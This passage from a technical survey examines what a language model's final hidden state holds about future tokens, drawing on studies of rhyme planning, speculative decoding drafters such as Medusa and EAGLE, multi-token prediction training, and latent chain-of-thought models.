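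Probes could read response length from the hidden states, but this information had little effect on the models' own estimates. When asked how long their responses would be, base models gave estimates almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers can test planning more directly in rhyming verse, by changing a planned word and seeing whether the line changes with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it came to end the next line with "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to break the model's computation into features that typically correspond to recognisable concepts or words.

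*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token, before the second line began. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word of the line, but only when the researchers did this at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

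This evidence places the plan at the newline, but it is less clear which layer holds it, because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to every later one. Later positions never read the newline's final hidden state, so the effect can't come from that state.

Work on open models suggests that this kind of planning depends on model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the second line's rhyme from states at several positions. The newline's advantage over the first generated position grew with scale in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reversed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen3 models. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme at the end of the second line. The result is a little ambiguous, because a state at the end of the first line may represent the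 sound of the word just written. The model could look up that sound when it needs a rhyme, without having chosen the rhyming word in advance.

Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan for the rhyme at the newline. Adding a feature for a rhyme word there made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 lines and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Such features affected the rhyme only when added at or next to the last position before the rhyming word, and even there the effect was strong enough to change the generated text in only two of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

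These features came from a search for directions that promote particular words, which could miss a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore replaced the newline's entire state, at every layer, with the state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is good evidence that the newline hardly affects the rhyme in these small models. They can presumably get the required sound by attending to the earlier lines when they reach the end of the new one. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the Claude finding applies, and doesn't claim to refute it.

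A model that plans a rhyme may not plan the rest of the line. If it did, changing the planned word should also change the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested this by removing the last word from lines written under steering and asking the model to complete them without steering. The model still gave the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. With steering left on, it was equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether the middle of the line came from the steered or the original version. In these models, the plan affected the last word but apparently not the words before it.

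*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes a similar test and describes an example from Gemma2 9B in which steering towards words ending in "-ight" is likely to also change the middle of the line. Models may differ here. In either case, the interventions change a rhyme or a single word, which is far less than a compressed version of the whole line.

### Meaning spread over the generated text

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that the states a model computes while writing a response add a lot to the final state at the end of the prompt. This suggests that the final state at the end of the prompt does not already hold the meaning of the whole response in an accessible form.

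Researchers gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and had it write 128 tokens. They then compared its final states with the vectors that DINOv2, an image model, produced for the matching pictures. The measure they used, centered kernel alignment, is high when captions of similar-looking pictures have similar vectors. Averaging the final states over all generated tokens gave a score of 0.410, and averaging them over the prompt's tokens gave 0.184.

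The average of the hidden states over the generated tokens also scored higher than the state at any single position. Combining the first, middle and last thirds of a response worked better than using any one of them, and this held for maths problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins. Averaging over the prompt did not improve the score in this way. Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens capture complementary parts of the meaning, so no single state contains all of it.

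But averaging can improve the score for another reason. Suppose every final state is the sum of the same topic vector, of length 1, and a next-word vector of length 3 that is at right angles to the topic vector and to all the other next-word vectors. The topic then accounts for 10% of a single state's squared length. In the average of nine such states, the next-word part shrinks to length 1, and the topic accounts for 50%. Similarity between averages would reflect the topic much better than similarity between single states, even though each state contained the whole topic vector.

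Wang and colleagues checked whether averaging alone could explain the gain. Adding random noise to the average lowered the score when captions were paired with the right pictures, but not when the pairs were shuffled, so the average does contain information about the scenes. The test doesn't show whether single states lack some of it, because the next-word part of a state is not random noise.

The gap between prompt and response is harder to explain by averaging. Some of it may come from the choice of layer, since the prompt's states did best at intermediate layers, while late layers did well for generated text. But changes in the score during the response also suggest new computation. When Wang and colleagues made the model begin its answer with "Let me recall what I know", the score rose sharply during that phrase, before the model had written anything about the scene. The phrase contains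 no information about the scene, so the model must have used those positions to put such information into a form the similarity measure could detect.

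## Training the final state to carry more than the next token

Reading several tokens from one hidden state can make text generation faster. A large model has to load all its weights from memory for every token it generates, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Guessing the next few tokens with little compute therefore saves time, provided the model can check the whole guess in one pass.

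Several working systems guess later tokens from the final state, and their results also test what that state contains. If an ordinary final state held the continuation in readable form, a small decoder attached to it should predict later tokens well without any change to the model.

### Guessing ahead and checking

In speculative sampling, a cheap drafter proposes several tokens, and the full model then computes its own probabilities for all of them at once. If the drafter gave token w the probability q(w) and the full model gives it p(w), the system accepts w with probability

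min(1, p(w)/q(w)).

At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement in proportion to max(0, p − q). *EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that the resulting text has the same distribution as text the full model generates alone.

The average acceptance rate is Σ min(p(w), q(w)), the overlap between the two distributions. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the drafter gives them 0.5 each, the rate is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Acceptance therefore measures how well the drafter predicts the model's distribution.

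### Extra heads on a frozen model

Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, attach extra readouts, called heads, to the final state h. Head k predicts the token k places after the next one:

p_k = softmax(U_k(h + SiLU(W_k h))).

SiLU is a simple non-linear function, W_k is a d × d matrix, and U_k has the same shape as W_U. Training starts with W_k at zero and U_k as a copy of W_U, so at first every head predicts the next token. In the Medusa-1 version, training changes only the heads.

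In an earlier post, also called *Medusa*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2023) report that on Vicuna chat models, the first head's top prediction for the token after next was right about 60% of the time, and the right token was among its top five predictions more than 80% of the time. Loss was higher for heads that predicted tokens further ahead, and at most five heads were needed.

The post gives no figure for a head that receives only the current token, so common word pairs may account for part of the 60%. That 60% also shouldn't be compared with 100%, because the head predicts the second token ahead while the next token is still unknown. Suppose "I" is followed by "am" with probability 0.6 and "always" with probability 0.4, and that "am" leads to "happy" and "always" to "eat" with probability 0.9 each. The best guess for the second token after "I" is "happy", so even a head that used everything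 in the state would be right only 54% of the time.

### What the model itself could predict

Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, calculated this limit from the model's own probabilities:

p(x_(t+2) | x_≤t) = Σ_y p(y | x_≤t) · p(x_(t+2) | x_≤t, y).

Here y runs over the possible next tokens. The calculation is slow because the model has to run once for each y, so they kept only the tokens that make up the top 99% of the probability.

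They then trained heads to predict the next two tokens on Pythia models translating German into English. Each head was a copy of the model's last layer followed by W_U, so it read h_(L−1) rather than the final state. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the second token was among the top five guesses.

| Method | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 68.2 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
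| Heads on a frozen model | 50.0 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| Heads and model trained together | 56.2 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| The same, with heads reading a mix of layers | 59.0 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 65.9 |

Heads on a frozen model score 14 to 19 points below the model's own predictions of the second token. The model can predict that token well, but one added layer can't extract the prediction from h_(L−1).

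Mehra and colleagues attribute the gap to early specialisation. They applied W_U to intermediate layers and found that, in the larger models, the result came close to the final output well before the last layer. From this they infer that the network has probably discarded information it would need for later tokens. The inference is weak, because a state can produce nearly the final output when W_U is applied and still hold other content in directions that barely affect that output. The slow calculation also has an advantage over any head because it runs the entire model again at the next position, with attention to every lower-layer state of the prompt. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how little a single layer can compute.

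Each figure is based on about 1,000 tokens, so differences of a point or two mean little. Most of the gains from mixing layers are that small.

### Giving the drafter the missing token

If uncertainty about the next token is a large part of the problem, supplying that token should help. *Hydra* (2024) does this by giving each head the embeddings of the tokens already drafted. In tests by Li and colleagues on Vicuna 13B, each round of drafting and checking produced 2.51 tokens on average with Medusa and 3.50 with Hydra.

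*EAGLE* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) goes further and predicts hidden states. Its drafter has a single transformer layer, which takes the model's final states up to position t and the tokens up to t + 1, and estimates the final state at t + 1. The model's own W_U turns the estimate into a token, and the drafter adds the estimate and the token to its input and repeats. Training minimises the distance between estimated and real states, plus a smaller penalty for errors in the token probabilities.

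Acceptance falls only slowly with distance. These are the percentages on a chat benchmark when the model always picks its most likely token:

| Model | First drafted token | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79 | 74 | 72 | 73 | 67 |
| Vicuna 13B | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 70 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 75 | 69 | 65 | 64 | 64 |

Each figure covers only drafts whose earlier tokens the model accepted. Multiplying the figures in the first row gives a chance of about 21% that the model accepts all five tokens. The nearly constant figures across each row don't show that one state is enough to predict five tokens, because the drafter also receives the tokens in between and can attend to the states of the whole text.

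A comparison of drafter inputs for Vicuna 7B separates these sources of help. Generation was 1.5 times as fast with a drafter that received only tokens, 1.9 times as fast with one that received only final states, and 2.8 times as fast with one that received both final states and the token just sampled. The final states therefore help a small drafter, but the largest gain came from adding the sampled token, which they can't contain because it is drawn at random after they are computed.

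### Why EAGLE-3 also reads lower layers

EAGLE improved little when Li and colleagues gave it more training data. They suspected that requiring its outputs to resemble real final states was limiting it, so they removed this requirement in EAGLE-3. They train the new drafter only to predict tokens, and they include its own earlier outputs in its training inputs so that errors don't build up when it drafts several tokens in a row.

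Without that requirement, the drafter's input no longer has to be the final state. EAGLE-3 takes one state each from a low, a middle and a high layer, joins them into a vector of 3d numbers, and reduces this to d with a learned matrix. Li and colleagues justify using several layers by citing the equivalence between the final state and the logits, which they say makes top-layer states "inherently limited to the next token".

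The equivalence alone doesn't prove the claim, since a strong enough decoder can recover much of the prompt from the same logits. The claim is more plausible if it is about how easily information can be extracted from the state. Content that matters only later has little effect on the likely next tokens, and a one-layer drafter may be unable to extract it.

Their test on Llama 3.1 8B supports this reading. Removing the old requirement raised the average yield per round from 4.05 to 5.37 tokens on the chat benchmark, and adding the lower layers raised it to 6.13. On school maths problems, the figures were 4.24, 5.22 and 6.23. The second increase is the relevant one because adding the lower layers changes only which states the drafter reads. Evidently, a small decoder can get information about later tokens from the lower layers that it doesn't get from the top layer, either because the top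 layer lacks that information or because it is harder to decode there.

### Training the model and the heads together

In ordinary training, the losses on tokens after t + 1 don't depend on the final state h_L(t), so their gradients with respect to it are zero. Adding a head that predicts token t + 2 from h_L(t) makes that token's gradient nonzero, and if the model isn't frozen, training will reshape the state to suit the head.

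In Medusa-2, Cai and colleagues trained Vicuna 7B along with its heads, and the speedup rose from 2.18 to 2.83 times. When they fine-tuned everything at once, the quality score of the model's answers fell from 6.17 to 5.93 out of 10. When they trained the heads first, then trained the heads and the model together with a higher learning rate for the heads, the score was 6.18.

Joint training also helped in every model that Mehra and colleagues tried, as the table shows, but next-token accuracy fell. When the heads read a mix of layers, accuracy was 3.5 to 6 points lower than in the same model fine-tuned without extra heads. One possible reason is that both predictions have to be encoded in the same d numbers. The model may also have needed more than one pass through the training data to converge.

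Gloeckle and colleagues, in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), trained models from the start to predict several future tokens at once. The gains on summarisation were small. Predicting four tokens instead of one raised a score for word overlap with reference summaries from 26.2 to 26.7 in models trained on 200 billion tokens, and from 27.1 to 27.4 in models trained on 500 billion.

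The method has nevertheless spread, partly because it speeds up generation. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, adds a module that combines the main model's state with the embedding of the actual next token, passes the result through one transformer layer, and predicts the token after it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that 85 to 90% of these second-token predictions are accepted, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next models use the same design.

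Joint training alone can't be credited with the difference between DeepSeek's 85 to 90% and Medusa's 60%, because DeepSeek's module receives the next token as input and Medusa's heads don't. EAGLE's 74 to 79% for the first drafted token is a closer comparison, though the models and texts differ. DeepSeek's module becomes less accurate when the system reuses it to predict further ahead than it was trained for. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that training three such prediction steps with shared weights raised the yield to 2.76 tokens per round, from 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2, on a private set of prompts.

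Even joint training does not necessarily make the final state a summary of the whole future. In the XOR process, if separate heads predict the second and third bits from the state at the first bit, keeping the first bit in that state does not improve their predictions. A head that also receives the second bit does need the first to predict the third. If the final state is its only other input, as in a simple Hydra head, that state must contain the first bit. DeepSeek's module could instead use attention to retrieve the first bit from the previous position, where the bit's embedding entered as the "next token". Whether training enriches the final state therefore depends on what other information is available to the head.

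### Predicting a representation of the next token

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, enrich the final state without looking further ahead. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied attention values.) Next Implicit Token Prediction asks the final state at t to predict how the model's own lower layers will represent token t + 1. The target z is the hidden state at t + 1 after about a fifth of the layers, where the token has already picked up some context. The extra loss is

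1 − cos(P(h_L(t)), z(t+1)),

where P is a small network that serves only during training. No gradient flows back through z, so the model can't lower the loss by making its targets easier. The total loss adds this term, with a weight of about 1, to the usual next-token loss.

Zhang and colleagues argue that next-token training lets final states drift into a narrow cone of similar directions, because the loss hardly changes as long as the right token scores highest. The cosine term penalises this drift. Ignoring P, if a state of length r already points at its target, moving it a small distance e in any perpendicular direction adds about e²/(2r²) to the loss.

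The NITP experiments used matched pairs of models trained from scratch. In the largest pair, with 9 billion parameters per model and about 1 billion active for each token, NITP raised the average score over 13 benchmarks from 40.3 to 42.9 and increased training computation by about 2%. Final states from NITP models also did better on 23 of 25 MTEB embedding tasks, and the models' next-token prediction was no worse.

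The results depended heavily on the choice of target. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the average score over five benchmarks was 21.1 with ordinary training and 23.6 with NITP, but it fell to 18.8 when the target was the current token's lower-layer state instead of the next token's. More detail about the next token helped, but forcing the final state to retain the current token seems to have done harm.

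In the 9-billion-parameter model, the extra loss settled at about 0.04, which means the predictions and targets had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Because the next word is often uncertain, they could agree this closely only if the targets for different words already pointed in similar directions. Much of what the final state learns to predict may therefore be common to all tokens. NITP's target is also only one token ahead, so its success is not evidence that the final state contains a compressed continuation of the text.

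### Feeding the final state back in

Normally, generation passes one sampled token to the next position. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, can skip the sampling for a number of steps and use the final state as the next input embedding. That state carries the whole distribution over tokens, and perhaps more, rather than a single vocabulary entry. Hao and colleagues reported that these states could represent several possible next steps of a problem at once, as in a breadth-first search.

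With the loop, the architecture no longer limits the final state h_L(t) to serving one prediction. Later positions depend on it directly, and the gradient of the answer loss passes back through it. Training also has to adapt the lower layers, because an ordinary model has only received token embeddings as input.

CODI, short for Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation, trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, while the student produces a fixed number of hidden states between two markers, feeding each back as the next input, and then answers. The student's training loss covers both its answer and how closely it matches the teacher's hidden states at the position just before the answer.

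Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined what these states contain, using a three-layer CODI model and a task with known intermediate results. The model receives numbers x_1, x_2, x_3 and computes

s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1 and s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1,

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For 6, 9 and 4, s_2 is 5 and the answer is 21.

The logit lens found s_2 at all six fed-back positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To test whether the model used s_2, Liang and Pan changed x_2 and then restored one state at a time from the original run. Restoring the state at the opening marker after the second layer brought back full accuracy. Restoring the first fed-back position recovered around 80% and the second around 70% in the earlier layers, but restoring later positions recovered nothing, even though s_2 was readable there too. The later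 copies may still be useful, because the uncorrected earlier copies could have outweighed them.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about the loop through the final state. A probe could read s_2 at the opening marker, before the model had fed any state back, so ordinary attention had done the multiplication. The fed-back positions then carried the result, and the answer position retrieved it by attending to them. The third number, x_3, reached the answer position directly. Attention reads the layers below the last, and the interventions don't distinguish that route from the loop.

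When a problem had two intermediate results, the model formed both, but with three or more, usually only the last one or two were readable, and there was no sign of a full chain of steps. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier detail the task lets a model discard. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer matters. If 50 is replaced with a prime number, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different values distinct. In that case, the readable intermediate results largely vanished and accuracy fell. Other studies of latent reasoning that they cite also found shortcuts, so a training method that lets the final state carry reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will carry each step.

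### Is the final state fit only for choosing a token?

One could conclude from next-token specialisation that the final state should never be reused for anything else. On this argument, the last layer translates abstract content into word scores, so it belongs with W_U as part of the readout, and any second task will conflict with the first. A model that loops should then send back the state from before the last layer and insert it after the first layer, where the opposite translation, from words to abstract content, is complete. This argument rests on an intuition about how the layers divide the work, and its predictions can be tested on the systems above.

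This account is roughly right for ordinary models. It correctly predicts both EAGLE-3's gain from using lower layers and the harm from making the final state retain the current word. But setting aside a single layer is probably not enough. The heads that Mehra and colleagues attached to frozen models already read the state from before the last layer, and they still fell far short of the model's own forecast.

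Training the final state for a second task need not conflict with next-token prediction. NITP and contrastive training both made final states better embeddings, and NITP did so without making next-token prediction worse. Conflict seems to depend on whether the second task needs information that also helps predict the next token. Coconut and CODI show that a model can learn to use its final state as input, but none of the experiments here compares that loop with one that bypasses the outer layers.

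Success after this training shows that the final state can hold more than ordinary training puts there. It can't show that the extra content was there before, because training changed the state as well as the component that reads it. Tests with the model frozen are the relevant evidence for ordinary models. They found a useful but unreliable hint of the second token, which became much more useful once the drafter was given the first.
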